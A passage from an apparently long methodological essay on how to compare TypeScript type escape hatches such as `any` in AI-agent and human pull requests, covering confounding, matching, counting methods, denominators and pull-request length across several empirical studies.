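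The simplest fix is to include every pull request that changes a `.ts` or `.tsx` file, whatever the change contains. Most would have no `any`, and including them would show how often authors manage without it.

### Projects, months, tasks and people

Even with perfect labels and a neutral filter, the two groups could differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code. *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (2026) defines confounding as a common cause influencing both the practice under study and the outcome. Here the practice is using an agent, and the outcome is the number of `any`s.

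The project is the most obvious common cause. Imagine one project with strict compiler settings, where every author averages 0.1 `any`s per pull request, and one with loose settings, where every author averages 2. The strict project has 90 human pull requests and 10 agentic ones, and the loose project has the reverse. Across both projects, the agentic pull requests average 1.81 `any`s and the human ones 0.29. Agents appear to add about six times as many as humans, although the two groups have the same average within each project.

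The dates of the pull requests matter because compilers, project rules and agents change over time. Codex, the largest source of pull requests in AIDev, appeared only in May 2025, while the human sample runs from the start of 2025 to the cutoff.

People also give agents different work from what they do themselves. Watanabe and colleagues classified 213 agentic and 221 human pull requests by purpose, by hand, and allowed each to have several purposes.

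| Purpose | Agentic | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Adding features | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |

The gap in tests could affect how often `any` appears, because tests often pass an incomplete stand-in object to the code they check, and `any` or a type assertion is a quick way to get the compiler to accept it. Suppose that pull requests with tests average 2 `any`s and all others 0.5, whoever writes them. With the shares above, agents would average 0.78 and humans 0.57, a ratio of 1.4. On assumptions like these, a different mix of tasks could produce a visible gap, but one far smaller than ninefold. The mix in Lee and colleagues' filtered sample may be different again. Agents also combined several purposes in 39.9% of their pull requests,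 against 12.2% for humans, which is one reason their pull requests are often longer.

Finally, the developers who use agents may not be typical. Someone new to TypeScript might rely on an agent more and also be less likely to notice an `any`. Some of the type-unsafe code attributed to the agent would then be due to the user's inexperience.

### Comparing like with like

Researchers have several ways to deal with this, and each discards data or adds an assumption. One is matching. *Stop Comparing Apples and Oranges*, which Nocera, Saarimäki and colleagues presented at MSR 2026, is about this method, and its full title, as listed in the MSR programme, includes the claim that matching gives "better results".

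The least demanding requirement is that both groups of pull requests come from the same period. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) takes equal numbers of agentic and human pull requests from each quarter of the year, for a total of 2,275 each, but the two groups may still come from different projects. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* goes further and keeps only projects with at least ten pull requests from each group. It also takes at most 200 agentic pull requests from any one project, so that a few busy projects can't dominate the result.

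Matching pairs each agentic pull request with a similar human one. *VeeReview* (2026) looks for a partner of similar size in the same project, within 90 days, and uses each human pull request only once. Of 3,760 agentic pull requests, 2,194 had no eligible partner and another 102 were of unknown size, which left at most 39%. Those come from projects where people still write plenty of code without a visible agent, so the result may not hold for projects where agents do most of the work.

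It is not obvious whether each agent pull request should be compared with a human one by the same person. Watanabe and colleagues sampled human pull requests by the same developers who had submitted the agent ones, which keeps skill and personal style constant. But these developers were known users of Claude Code, and some of their "human" pull requests may contain code it wrote without the credit line. They also had to go back as far as April 2024 to find enough pull requests. *VeeReview* instead excludes anyone who had used an agent in the same project. This makes the labels more reliable, but the two groups then consist of different people. For `any`, it would be sensible to use both methods and check whether the results agree.

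Fixed effects use more of the data. The researcher fits an equation in which every project has its own baseline:

```text
number of `any`s = project baseline + month baseline + b × agentic + error
```

`agentic` is 1 for an agentic pull request and 0 for a human one, so *b* is the average difference between the two kinds within the same project, after allowing for the month. In the example with the strict and the loose project, *b* would be zero. A project with only one kind of author doesn't help estimate *b*.

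Adjusting for differences between projects can reverse a result, as it did in Barrak and colleagues' analysis of infrastructure pull requests. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of the human ones, a lead of 8.5 percentage points for the agents. Adjusting for size, tool and month reduced that lead to 6.2 points, and adding project baselines turned it into a deficit of 4.0 points. Developers had used silent agents mostly in projects with high merge rates, where maintainers merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

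*Testing with Coding Agents* found the opposite pattern, in which pooling had hidden a difference. Across all 391 Java projects, 60.1% of agentic and 59.4% of human pull requests changed test code. Within the same project, and for changes of equal size, agentic pull requests had 1.65 times the odds of changing test code. The difference also varied a good deal from project to project. Neither study counted types, so they show that the `any` result could change a lot, but not in which direction.

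The infrastructure study also has a code-quality comparison of 2,645 matched pairs, each with one agentic and one human pull request from the same project and period. In these pairs, 10.4% of agentic and 10.3% of human pull requests introduced a "sustainability smell", a setting that may waste computing resources or make the system hard to maintain. Both pull requests introduced one in 95 pairs, more than three times as many as expected by chance, so the project had a strong influence. If `any` also clusters by project, the choice of projects will matter a great deal.

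Comparing pull requests within each type of task, such as refactoring or tests, keeps differences in the mix of work from skewing the results. A GPT model labelled each of AIDev's curated agentic pull requests by task, but a researcher would have to label the human ones in the same way. These labels can be unreliable. Barrak and colleagues reviewed 20 rejected agentic pull requests that their model had labelled as tests and found that only seven were. Splitting the data by task also shrinks the samples quickly. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares only fixes for slow code, in AIDev projects with pull requests from both groups, and removes AI-assisted work from the human group. From 810 projects, that left 247 agentic and 128 human fixes.

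A before-and-after design avoids having to label individual pull requests. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compares how open-source projects changed after adopting Cursor with how similar projects changed without adopting it. The researchers matched projects by propensity score, the estimated probability that a project would adopt Cursor given its known characteristics. The same method could be applied to `any`. If adopters went from 10 new `any`s a month to 18, and the comparison projects went from 10 to 13, the estimated effect of adoption would be 8 − 3 = 5 more a month.

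*Testing with Coding Agents* reports that the Cursor study found a large but temporary gain in speed and a lasting rise in code complexity and in warnings from code-checking tools. If used to study `any`, this design would have the great advantage of counting the work of silent agents along with everything else in the project. But it measures what happens to a project that adopts an agent, including any change in how much code people write and how carefully they review it, so it can't be used to identify who wrote a particular `any`. It also assumes that both groups of projects would otherwise have developed in the same way. The researchers call their matching acceptable but imperfect, and a project that adopts Cursor may be hiring new developers or rushing towards a release in the same month.

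## Counting type constructs in a diff

Even with correct labels and well-matched pull requests, different counting methods can give very different totals for the same change. Lee and colleagues used regular expressions, which search a diff as plain text. A parser also works out the structure of the code, and a compiler works out both the structure and the type of every value.

### One diff, three counts

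Suppose a pull request adds the file below. The function `find`, which is defined in another file, takes a user's ID as text and returns a `User`, or `undefined` if there is no such user.

```diff
+import { find as findUser } from "./users";
+
+// Greets any saved user
+export function greetSaved(text: string, quiet) {
+  const saved = JSON.parse(text);
+  const user = findUser(saved.id)!;
+  const note: any = document.getElementById("note");
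+  const form = document.getElementById("reply") as HTMLFormElement;
+  form.hidden = !quiet;
+  note.textContent = user.name + ", any news?";
+}
```

A crude text search for the words `any` and `as` and the character `!` finds `any` three times: in the comment, in the type of `note`, and in the text ", any news?". It finds `as` twice, but the one in the import only gives `find` a new name. It also finds two exclamation marks, a non-null assertion after `findUser(saved.id)` and a "not" before `quiet`. The search therefore counts seven escape hatches when the code contains three.

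Even with a better pattern, a text search can count too many constructs or too few. Searching for `: any` skips the comment and the text in this diff, but it would match a comment like `// TODO: any better name?` and miss the `any` in `Array<any>`.

A parser avoids these mistakes by turning code into an abstract syntax tree, which has a labelled node for each piece of syntax (Goldberg, *ASTs and typescript-eslint*). The line `1 + 2;` becomes four nodes: the statement, the addition and the two numbers. In the diff above, the parser treats the `any` after `note` as a type and the other two as parts of a comment and a string. Renamed imports, type assertions, negations and non-null assertions also have different labels, so counting nodes by label gives the correct total of three.

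Bogner and Merkel (2022), in *To Type or Not to Type?*, found 79,735 uses of `any` in 305 applications, using the rule against explicit `any` in typescript-eslint, ESLint's TypeScript plug-in. They replaced each project's ESLint configuration with one containing only this rule, so the count didn't depend on which rules a project had chosen. Developers can also turn a rule off with a comment, so a researcher should tell ESLint to ignore those comments. Counting suppression comments such as `@ts-ignore` requires a separate rule. By default, according to typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript*, that rule allows `@ts-expect-error` if an explanation of at least three characters follows it, so the default settings would undercount suppression comments.

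A parser needs the whole file, because a diff may show a line from the middle of a multi-line comment without the comment's opening mark. Researchers therefore have to fetch each file as it was before and after the change.

The syntax tree still doesn't show everything that the compiler leaves unchecked. The parameter `quiet` has no type, so it is an implicit `any`, which the compiler reports if `noImplicitAny` is on. The variable `saved` is also an `any`, although the word doesn't appear in the code, because TypeScript's library declares that `JSON.parse` returns `any`. The compiler doesn't report this one, even with `noImplicitAny` on. typescript-eslint calls `any` "infectious" because it can spread this way.

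Finding such cases takes typed lint rules, which use the compiler to get the type of each value. Goldberg explains in *Typed Linting* that these rules can use information from other files, while ordinary rules examine one file at a time. Five typed rules report an `any` value when the code assigns it, passes it to a function, calls it, reads a field from it or returns it. In this diff they report four uses: assigning the result of `JSON.parse` to `saved`, reading `saved.id`, passing that ID to `findUser`, and accessing `note.textContent`.

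| What the method reports | Text search | Syntax tree | Compiler and lint rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit `any` | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Type assertions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-null assertions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Implicit `any` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses of an `any` value | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Adding the last row to the others would be a mistake because three of its four reports come from a single call to `JSON.parse`, and a longer function that used `saved` ten more times would produce at least ten more reports. The syntax tree gives the right kind of count for measuring how often authors override the type checker. The typed rules are better for measuring how much code ends up unchecked.

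An `any` can also affect lines outside the diff. If an author changes the `address` field of `User` to `any`, every use of an address elsewhere in the project loses its checking, although none of those lines changed. To measure this, a researcher would have to run the typed rules on the whole project before and after the change and subtract. That means installing each project's libraries as they were at the time, and each run takes about as long as type-checking the project. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026) gives a build time of 125.7 seconds for the large code editor VS Code under TypeScript 6. Even if every project were that large, two runs for each of Lee and colleagues' 814 pull requests would take only about 57 hours. (TypeScript 7 builds VS Code in 10.6 seconds, but version 7.0 came without the programming interface that typescript-eslint needs.)

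### Added, removed and net counts

A diff records changed lines, and a line can change without any change in its types. Here an author has only run a formatting tool:

```diff
-function save(data: any, id: string) {
+function save(
+  data: any,
+  id: string,
+) {
```

The added count is 1, the removed count is 1, and the net count, additions minus removals, is 0. Counting only additions would attribute to this author an `any` that was already there. The same happens when someone moves a function to another file, because the diff shows the old copy as removed and the new one as added. The 2.16 and 0.24 `any`s per pull request in the TypeScript study are counts of additions, so they may include old `any`s that agents or humans moved.

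Net counts can also mislead. A pull request that replaces an `any` with a proper type in one function and adds an `any` to another has a net count of 0, the same as one that changes no types. Deleting an obsolete file that contains 40 `any`s gives a net count of −40 but makes the remaining code no safer.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) counts mocks, the stand-in objects that tests use, and treats a name as new only if it appears in the added lines and not in the deleted ones. This rule wouldn't work directly for `any`, since every `any` looks the same and a single deleted one would cancel all the additions. But a parser can match each `any` by its place in the code, for example "the parameter `data` of the function `save`". In the formatting example, that place has an `any` both before and after the change, so the number of new ones is zero.

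### The first version and the merged version

People often edit an agent's pull request before it is merged, so the first commit is better evidence of what the agent does without correction. The merged version shows what the project accepted after review.

*Testing with Coding Agents* keeps only merged pull requests, because they reflect practices that projects accept and because the project can be compared before and after the change. Lee and colleagues also included rejected and undecided pull requests, and they don't specify which version of each pull request they counted. Maintainers had accepted 25.3% of the human pull requests and rejected 2.6%, so about 72% were undecided, compared with about 12% of the agentic ones. Many of the human pull requests may therefore have been unfinished. Keeping only the merged ones would leave about 250 agentic and 68 human pull requests.

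Code can also be removed soon after it is merged. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* reports that developers removed symbols (names defined in the code, such as function names) after a median of 3 days if an agent had introduced them and 34 days if a human had. Nobody seems to have measured this for `any`. If the same pattern holds, counting at merge time would overstate how much agent-written type-unsafe code stays in a project.

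### Generated files, declaration files and tests

Tools, not humans or agents, write some of the code in a pull request. Many projects use a tool that generates TypeScript from a description of a server's data, and one run can add hundreds of `any`s. Kraishan excludes diffs with more than 5,000 added lines on the assumption that a tool generated them. This limit is easy to apply, but it keeps short generated files and may discard long changes that an agent wrote. Folder names such as `generated` and "do not edit" notices at the top of files are better signs of generated code.

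Declaration files (`.d.ts`) should also be counted separately, because a developer who needs a library without published types may write a short declaration file that gives everything in it the type `any`. The documentation for typescript-eslint's *no-explicit-any* rule lists missing library types among the situations where `any` can be necessary, along with projects still moving to TypeScript and code too complex for the type system to describe.

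Tests matter most here, because agents write so many of them and because tests often use an assertion to pass an incomplete object:

```ts
const user = { name: "Ada" } as any;
expect(greeting(user)).toBe("Hello, ADA");
```

This `any` can't crash the program for a customer, because customers never run the tests. But Hora and Robbes point out that mocks can stop matching the code they imitate. The compiler will often report the mismatch if the mock has a proper type, but it can't if the mock is cast with `as any`.

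Hora and Robbes examined about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python projects that contained an agent's configuration files. Agents changed tests in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for everyone else. Among the commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Overall, 8.1% of agent commits and 3.4% of other commits added a mock to a test.

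Part of the gap in mocks between agents and others comes from the choice of projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others. In the 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, and the effect size was negligible.

Hora and Robbes searched for names containing words like "mock", "stub" and "fake", so we can't tell from their figures how many of these mocks needed a type assertion. But they did find that agents write more mocks, where assertions are most convenient. Lee and colleagues don't mention separating tests from other code, so some of their ninefold difference could come from tests, which would make it less worrying for the software's users.

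Separating the two is cheap. Hora and Robbes treat a TypeScript file as a test if its name ends in `test.ts` or `spec.ts`, or if it is in a folder with "test" in its path. (The folder rule would also match a folder called `latest`.)

### What the compiler settings hide

The same unchecked parameter can count as one `any` in one project and none in another, depending on whether the compiler option `noImplicitAny` is on. TypeScript's documentation for the option gives the example of a function `fn(s)` that calls `s.subtr(3)`, a misspelling of `substr`. The compiler accepts this code when the option is off, but requires the author to give `s` a type when it is on. The compiler then reports the misspelling if the author writes `s: string`, but writing `s: any` hides it again and adds one to the count of explicit `any`s.

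The need for non-null assertions also depends on the compiler settings. In strict mode, the compiler reports an error when code uses a value that could be null or undefined, and a `!` suppresses that error. Without that check, the compiler doesn't report these errors, so developers don't need the `!`.

Strict settings can therefore lead authors to write more explicit escape hatches, even when the code is safer overall. They can also coincide with fewer, since a team that chooses strict settings may also forbid `any`. Without knowing each project's settings, a researcher can't tell which effect is stronger.

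All the pull requests in the TypeScript study date from before March 2026, when strict mode became the default. Microsoft advises projects that relied on the old default to turn strict mode off explicitly. A project that upgrades without doing so may face hundreds of new errors, and silencing them with `any` will make the count jump, even though those values were already unchecked. Studies of how `any` use changed during 2026 have to account for this.

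One solution is to turn on `noImplicitAny` for every project, regardless of its own settings, compile the code before and after each pull request, and add the new implicit `any`s to the new explicit ones. An author who leaves a type out then gets the same score as one who writes `any`.

### How accurate the counts are

Lee and colleagues tested the regular expressions on 50 hand-labelled pull requests. The expressions found 85% of the type-related pull requests (a recall of 0.85) but classified only 37 of the 50 correctly (an accuracy of 0.74). GPT-4o then made no errors on the pull requests that the expressions passed on to it.

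A perfect score on a small sample leaves room for a fair number of errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest error rate that would still give a perfect score at least 5% of the time is:

```text
(1 − p)^50 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058
```

So the real error rate could be almost 6%, or about 47 of the 814 pull requests. If the regular expressions had already removed some of the 50, the upper limit on the error rate would be higher, for example 9.5% with 30 left.

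Larger checks are feasible. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) uses a GPT model to sort pull requests by purpose and compares its answers with 384 labels assigned by hand. A perfect score on 384 labels would bring the upper limit on the error rate below 1%. Sampling agentic and human pull requests separately also helps. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) plans to do this by inspecting 50 of each by hand. If only a third of Lee and colleagues' sample of 50 were human, the error rate in the human group could still be as high as about 16% despite a perfect score.

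These scores are for the filter that selected pull requests about types. A more basic gap is that the paper reports no test of the program that counted the `any`s and produced the main result. Hora and Robbes did check their counter by reading 100 of the commits it had flagged. They found that 94 really added mocks, a precision of 94%, but this check doesn't measure how many mocks the program missed.

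An unchecked pattern can badly distort a count. In a September 2026 study of five agents, Kraishan searched added code for signs of path traversal, a weakness that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder by putting `../` in a file name. JavaScript and TypeScript files also often use `../` to import code from a neighbouring folder, as in `import { find } from "../users"`. The first version of the pattern matched these imports and inflated the number of path traversal findings about 150-fold. Kraishan noticed the problem during development and limited the pattern to places where the code opens a file.

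He also planted known defects in sample code to see whether his patterns would find them. This is a good test for missed defects, but a pattern that matches almost everything would pass it. Finding false alarms requires reading a sample of the matches.

### Errors that depend on the author

An inaccurate counter can still give a fair comparison if its errors affect both groups in the same proportion. For each group:

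```text
observed average = recall × true average + false matches per pull request
```

If the counter misses 15% of the `any`s in both groups and has no false matches, the ratio between agents and humans stays the same. False matches distort the ratio even when both groups have the same number per pull request. If agents add 2.0 `any`s per pull request and humans add 0.2, and the counter adds 0.2 false matches per pull request to each group, the measured ratio is 2.2 to 0.4, or 5.5 instead of 10.

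A text search that makes errors at different rates on agent and human code can show a difference where none exists, and agents do write differently from humans in ways that could confuse such a search. In Kraishan's data, comments made up 7.6% of the added lines in the median Claude Code diff and 6.5% in the median Copilot diff, while the median human diff had no comments. Suppose a Claude Code pull request adds 495 lines, the median for that agent, and one comment line in 50 contains the word "any". A search that doesn't skip comments would then find about 0.75 false `any`s in it, three times the human average in the TypeScript study. The median Codex and Devin diffs had no comments either, so this error probably couldn't explain the high overall average for agents.

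Blind annotation can test for such errors. A researcher samples pull requests from each group, including some in which the counter found nothing, and removes everything that identifies the author, such as account names, branch names, descriptions and credit lines. Two people then mark every escape hatch by hand without seeing the counter's results. Comparing their marks with the counter's gives precision and recall for each group. If these differ between the groups, the researcher can correct each group's average or fix the counter.

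The human sample has to be larger than the agentic one. Human pull requests average 0.24 `any`s each, so 100 of them contain only about 24, which is too few for a good estimate of recall, while 400 contain nearly 100. The annotators may recognise an agent's style from its comments. Asking them to guess the author of each pull request after marking it shows how well the blinding worked.

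## Choosing what to divide the count by

Even an accurate count of `any` means little until researchers divide it by some measure of output. Lee and colleagues divided by the number of pull requests, so an agent that writes longer pull requests will probably have a higher rate even if it is no more likely to use `any` in a given amount of code.

### Five measures

```text
per pull request   = added `any`s / pull requests
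per 1,000 lines    = 1,000 × added `any`s / added TypeScript lines
per type position  = added `any`s / places where a type could be written
presence rate      = pull requests with an added `any` / pull requests
net change         = added `any`s − removed `any`s
```

The count per pull request measures how much type-unsafe code a maintainer receives with each one. Someone who reviews ten agentic pull requests a week, at an average of 2.16 `any`s each, has about 22 `any`s to check, however long the pull requests are. But this measure depends on how the work is split. A feature with six `any`s averages 6 per pull request if it arrives as one and 2 if it arrives as three. Agents combine several purposes in one pull request more often than humans do, which raises their average for a reason unrelated to types.

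Density, the count per 1,000 added lines, suits a team that needs a certain amount of code and wants to know how much type-unsafe code it will contain.

The count per type position comes closest to measuring the author's tendency to choose `any`. A type position is a place where the author wrote a type or could have written one:

```ts
function save(data: any, id: string) {
  const time = new Date();
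  store(id, data, time);
  console.log("Saved " + id);
  return time;
}
```

This function has four type positions: `data`, `id`, `time` and the function's result. The author annotated two and left the compiler to infer the others. One of the four is an explicit `any`, so the rate is 25%. A parser can find these positions, but the researcher must first decide details such as whether `Array<any>` counts as one position or two. Type positions are the wrong denominator for non-null assertions, because a `!` can follow almost any expression. The right denominator is the number of values that might be null or undefined, which only the compiler can identify.

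Barrak and colleagues' study of infrastructure code gives a reason to count opportunities. The sustainability smells they looked for arose mainly when a pull request created new infrastructure. A pull request that only edits a setting has little chance of introducing one, whoever writes it. Likewise, a TypeScript change that only rewords an error message gives its author no opportunity to write `any`.

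The presence rate is the share of pull requests that contain at least one `any`, so reviewers can use it to estimate how often they will see one. A single pull request with 50 of them can't distort the rate, because it counts the same as a pull request with one. But the rate depends on the length of the pull requests. If every added line has a 0.2% chance of containing an `any`, independently of the other lines, about 10% of 50-line pull requests will have at least one, and about 63% of 500-line ones will.

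Net change shows whether the project ends up with more `any`s or fewer. *Testing with Coding Agents* uses a similar measure for test smells, which are signs of badly designed tests. It runs a detector on the whole project before and after each pull request and subtracts, so that untouched code cancels out. Agentic pull requests had a smaller net increase in smells than human ones when they added tests, and a larger increase when they changed existing tests. Both differences were borderline, and neither appeared in a comparison of individual test methods. But because the differences ran in opposite directions, a single net figure could hide both, which is a reason to report new code and edits separately.

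### An invented example

This invented example has the same averages per pull request as the TypeScript study. One hundred agentic pull requests contain 216 new `any`s, 40,000 added lines and 9,000 type positions. One hundred human pull requests contain 24 new `any`s, 8,000 added lines and 1,200 type positions. Thirty of the agentic pull requests and 15 of the human ones contain at least one `any`.

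| Measure | Agentic | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `any`s per pull request | 2.16 | 0.24 | 9.0 |
| `any`s per 1,000 added lines | 5.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| `any`s per 100 type positions | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Presence rate | 30% | 15% | 2.0 |

All four ratios are correct. The ratio of 9.0 is the product of three smaller ones:

```text
9.0  =  5.0  (added lines per pull request: 400 against 80)
      × 1.5  (type positions per line: 0.225 against 0.15)
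      × 1.2  (`any`s per type position: 0.024 against 0.02)
```

Most of the difference here comes from length. These agents also write code with more types in it, and only the last factor, 1.2, reflects a greater tendency to choose `any` when writing a type. A maintainer still has reason to worry about the 9.0, because all 216 `any`s end up in the project, but the 1.2 is more relevant for evaluating the model that wrote the code.

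The same ninefold ratio can also be split using the presence rate, which is the share of pull requests that add at least one `any`. The rate for agents is twice the rate for humans. Among the pull requests that add an `any`, agents add 7.2 on average and humans add 1.6, a ratio of 4.5 (2.0 × 4.5 = 9.0).

If each group had added 8,000 lines with 1,200 type positions, the same counts of 216 and 24 would give a ratio of 9.0 on the first three measures, and the agents really would be nine times as inclined to write `any`. Lee and colleagues report neither added lines nor type positions, so their averages fit either case.

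Net changes don't compare well as a ratio. If the agents in the example also removed 100 old `any`s and the humans removed 20, the net changes would be +116 and +4, a ratio of 29. If the humans removed four more, their net change would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. Reporting the two net changes, or the difference between them, works better.

Researchers also have to decide whether to divide the total count by the total lines added or to average the rates of individual pull requests. Suppose one pull request adds 2 lines and another adds 998, and each contains one `any`. Dividing the totals gives 2 per 1,000 lines. Averaging the separate rates, 500 and about 1, gives about 250, because each pull request has equal weight regardless of length. Dividing the totals gives longer pull requests more weight. It is usually the safer choice for a density, as long as no single pull request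 dominates the totals.

### How long pull requests really are

In Kraishan's data, the median pull request was far longer for Claude Code than for humans, but only somewhat longer for the other four agents. Claude Code opened 459 of the 33,596 agentic pull requests. Other studies report quite different gaps between agents and humans.

| Study | Pull requests | Measure of length | Agentic median | Human median |
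|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Five agents, all languages | Changed lines | 61 to 96; Claude Code 495 | 52 |
| *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* | Closed pull requests in AIDev | Changed lines | 90 | 88 |
| Watanabe and colleagues | Claude Code and the same developers' own work | Added lines at first submission | 48 | 24 |
| *Testing with Coding Agents* | Merged pull requests in Java projects | Changed lines without comments or blanks | 93 | 52 |

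*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) instead found that human pull requests were longer than agents' in its sample of merged AIDev pull requests. This may be partly because it added up the lines in every commit. A line written in one commit and rewritten in the next counts more than once, and human pull requests typically had more commits.

Claude Code's median pull request is about ten times as long in Kraishan's data as in Watanabe and colleagues' data. The length of an agent's pull requests evidently depends heavily on who is using it, for what, and when the researcher measures, so a length found in one sample can't be assumed for another.

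None of these medians can be used to correct the published ninefold figure, because they cover all kinds of pull request, in several languages or in Java, while Lee and colleagues' figure comes from 814 pull requests that passed a filter for type-related changes. A median is also a poor guide to a total, because a few very long pull requests can hold most of the code. If the number of `any`s rises in proportion to length, length alone could explain the ninefold difference only if the agentic pull requests in that sample were nine times as long on average as the human ones. The medians for four of the five agents make this seem unlikely, but checking it would require the line counts of the 814.

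### Findings per pull request

The best-known comparison of AI and human pull requests, CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), doesn't adjust for length. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without, which it assumed were human. The AI pull requests averaged 10.83 findings, about 1.7 times the human average of 6.45. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* adds that automated tools reviewed the code, and that the 90th percentile for AI pull requests was 26 findings, more than double the human figure.

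CodeRabbit says it normalised every finding to issues per 100 pull requests. This multiplies both averages by 100 but doesn't correct for any difference in length. In the Java projects of *Testing with Coding Agents*, the median agentic pull request was 1.8 times as long as the median human one. A gap of that size in CodeRabbit's sample could account for the whole difference in issue counts. CodeRabbit's sponsored article *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* suggests that there is a gap when it warns that agents make it easy to submit very large changes.

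The figure is still useful for estimating reviewers' workload, which is the problem CodeRabbit's product addresses. But it doesn't show that AI makes more mistakes in the same amount of code. None of the company's ten main findings concerns escape hatches.

Adjusting for the length of code changes can considerably alter a comparison between agents. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a code-checking tool, before and after each of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. Cursor's fixes introduced 8.3 new issues on average, Claude Code's 4.6, Copilot's 2.2, Devin's 1.0 and Codex's 0.5. When they divided the issues by thousands of changed lines, they found no statistically significant difference between the agents, although Cursor's median stayed somewhat higher. They conclude that longer changes account for most of the gap in raw counts.

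That is plausible, but the samples for some agents were very small. Claude Code had 15 fixes and Cursor had 40, and a single fix introduced 233 of Cursor's 331 issues. Without it, Cursor's average would be 2.5 issues per fix. With so few fixes, a test could easily miss a real difference in issues per line. The study has no human group and doesn't cover types.

### Smells per added line

Kraishan's September 2026 study compares agents with humans per line of code. It covers 37,623 pull requests, of which 4,027 are human. The human pull requests come only from the 810 projects that also had agentic ones, with a limit on the number from each project. The agentic pull requests evidently come from other projects too, because those 810 projects contain only 9,750 of them, while the study's comparison of how often projects reversed merged changes includes 17,756 from Codex alone.

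He searched for smells in the 8,933 pull requests that added Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code, 7,708 of them agentic and 1,225 human. Together they added about 1.35 million lines. For each pull request he calculated two densities:

```text
security density        = 100 × security smells / added lines
maintainability density = 100 × maintainability smells / added lines
```

A pull request with one hard-coded password in 50 added lines has a security density of 2 per 100 added lines. The maintainability smells include overly long lines and "to do" notes.

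The difference in security density between agents and humans was negligible for all five agents. Codex, Copilot and Cursor were slightly below the human level, Devin was at about the same level, and Claude Code was slightly above it. The presence rates differed more clearly, at 2.9% for agents and 4.6% for humans. Passwords and other credentials account for much of this gap, since they appeared in 0.9% of agentic and 2.2% of human pull requests. Among the agents, the presence rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code.

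Kraishan concludes that smell density is similar whoever writes the code. His method supports this less than it seems to, because he compared the densities by rank, and the ranking mostly reflects which pull requests had a smell at all. More than 90% of the pull requests in each of these groups had no security smell, so their density was zero however long they were. A 1,000-line pull request with one smell has a very low density, but it still ranks above all of them.

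His numbers support this. He measures the differences with Cliff's delta, a rank-based effect size that runs from −1 to 1, and gets −0.02 for Codex, −0.03 for Cursor and +0.05 for Claude Code. These agents' presence rates differ from the human rate by almost the same amounts, at −2.1, −3.0 and +4.9 percentage points. Dividing by lines hardly changed the result, and it did not remove the effect of length for Claude Code, whose pull requests were by far the longest and so had the most opportunities for a smell. Claude Code's total smells divided by its total lines might even have been below the human level.

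Kraishan also compared agents and humans within five bands of pull request size, which holds length constant better. He found no difference in security density in the four smaller bands, and a slightly lower density for agents in the band with the largest pull requests. This supports his view that agents don't write more security smells than humans at the same length, though smells may be too rare in short pull requests for a difference to show.

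Kraishan did not count type constructs, but his design could be reused for `any` if it did not rank pull requests by density. At least 76% of the human pull requests in the TypeScript study added no `any`, so ranking them this way would run into the same problem. Dividing total `any`s by total lines would be more informative.

### The case against lines

Dividing the count by lines of code gives padded code a lower rate. Suppose two authors write the same function with one `any` in it, but one uses 10 lines and the other uses 30 because of repeated code and long comments. The shorter version has a rate of 100 per 1,000 lines and the longer version 33, although each adds one unchecked value to the project and the longer version is harder to maintain.

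There is some evidence that agents write more code than necessary. In the bug fixes that Cynthia and colleagues studied, the most common code smell was the same text repeated in several places, and the third most common was an unused function parameter. Some agents also write more comments than humans, but even at Claude Code's median comment share of 7.6%, leaving comments out would raise a rate by only about 8%.

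The choice of denominator can strongly affect a result, as Kraishan's data on later maintenance show. For each merged pull request, he counted the commits that touched its most-changed file over the next 90 days, then divided by the number of lines changed in the pull request. The median was 0.5 commits per 100 changed lines for Claude Code and 5.3 for humans, which makes Claude Code's work look ten times as stable. But Claude Code's median pull request was also nearly ten times as long, and the difference in commit counts before the division was negligible.

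One argument for per-line rates is that longer code isn't always padding. An agent that adds a feature with its tests has done more work than a human who adds only the feature, and a count per pull request penalises the agent for the extra work. Researchers can also remove the most obvious padding before they count lines. *Testing with Coding Agents* leaves out comments, blank lines and changes in indentation. When an author replaces lines, it counts either the lines removed or the lines added, whichever is larger, so rewriting three lines as five gives a size of 5, not 8.

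Cleaning up the line count doesn't correct for repeated code or unneeded functions. Type positions are harder to inflate, because spreading a function over more lines adds none. An author can still inflate them by annotating types the compiler would infer, as in `const count: number = 0`. Counting only function parameters would avoid most of this, since the compiler usually can't infer their types. That measure would miss `any` elsewhere, but the comparison between authors would be cleaner.

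No denominator can show whether the extra code was worth having. If an agent writes 400 lines where 80 would do, its 2.16 `any`s harm the project even if its rate per position is normal. Studies should therefore report the count per pull request alongside any adjusted rate.

### Estimating the effect of length

Dividing by lines assumes that twice as many lines will contain twice as many `any`s. A regression can check this assumption. Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, describes the logarithm of the expected count as a sum:

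```text
fixed:      log(expected `any`s) = a + b × agentic + 1 × log(lines)
estimated:  log(expected `any`s) = a + b × agentic + c × log(lines)
```

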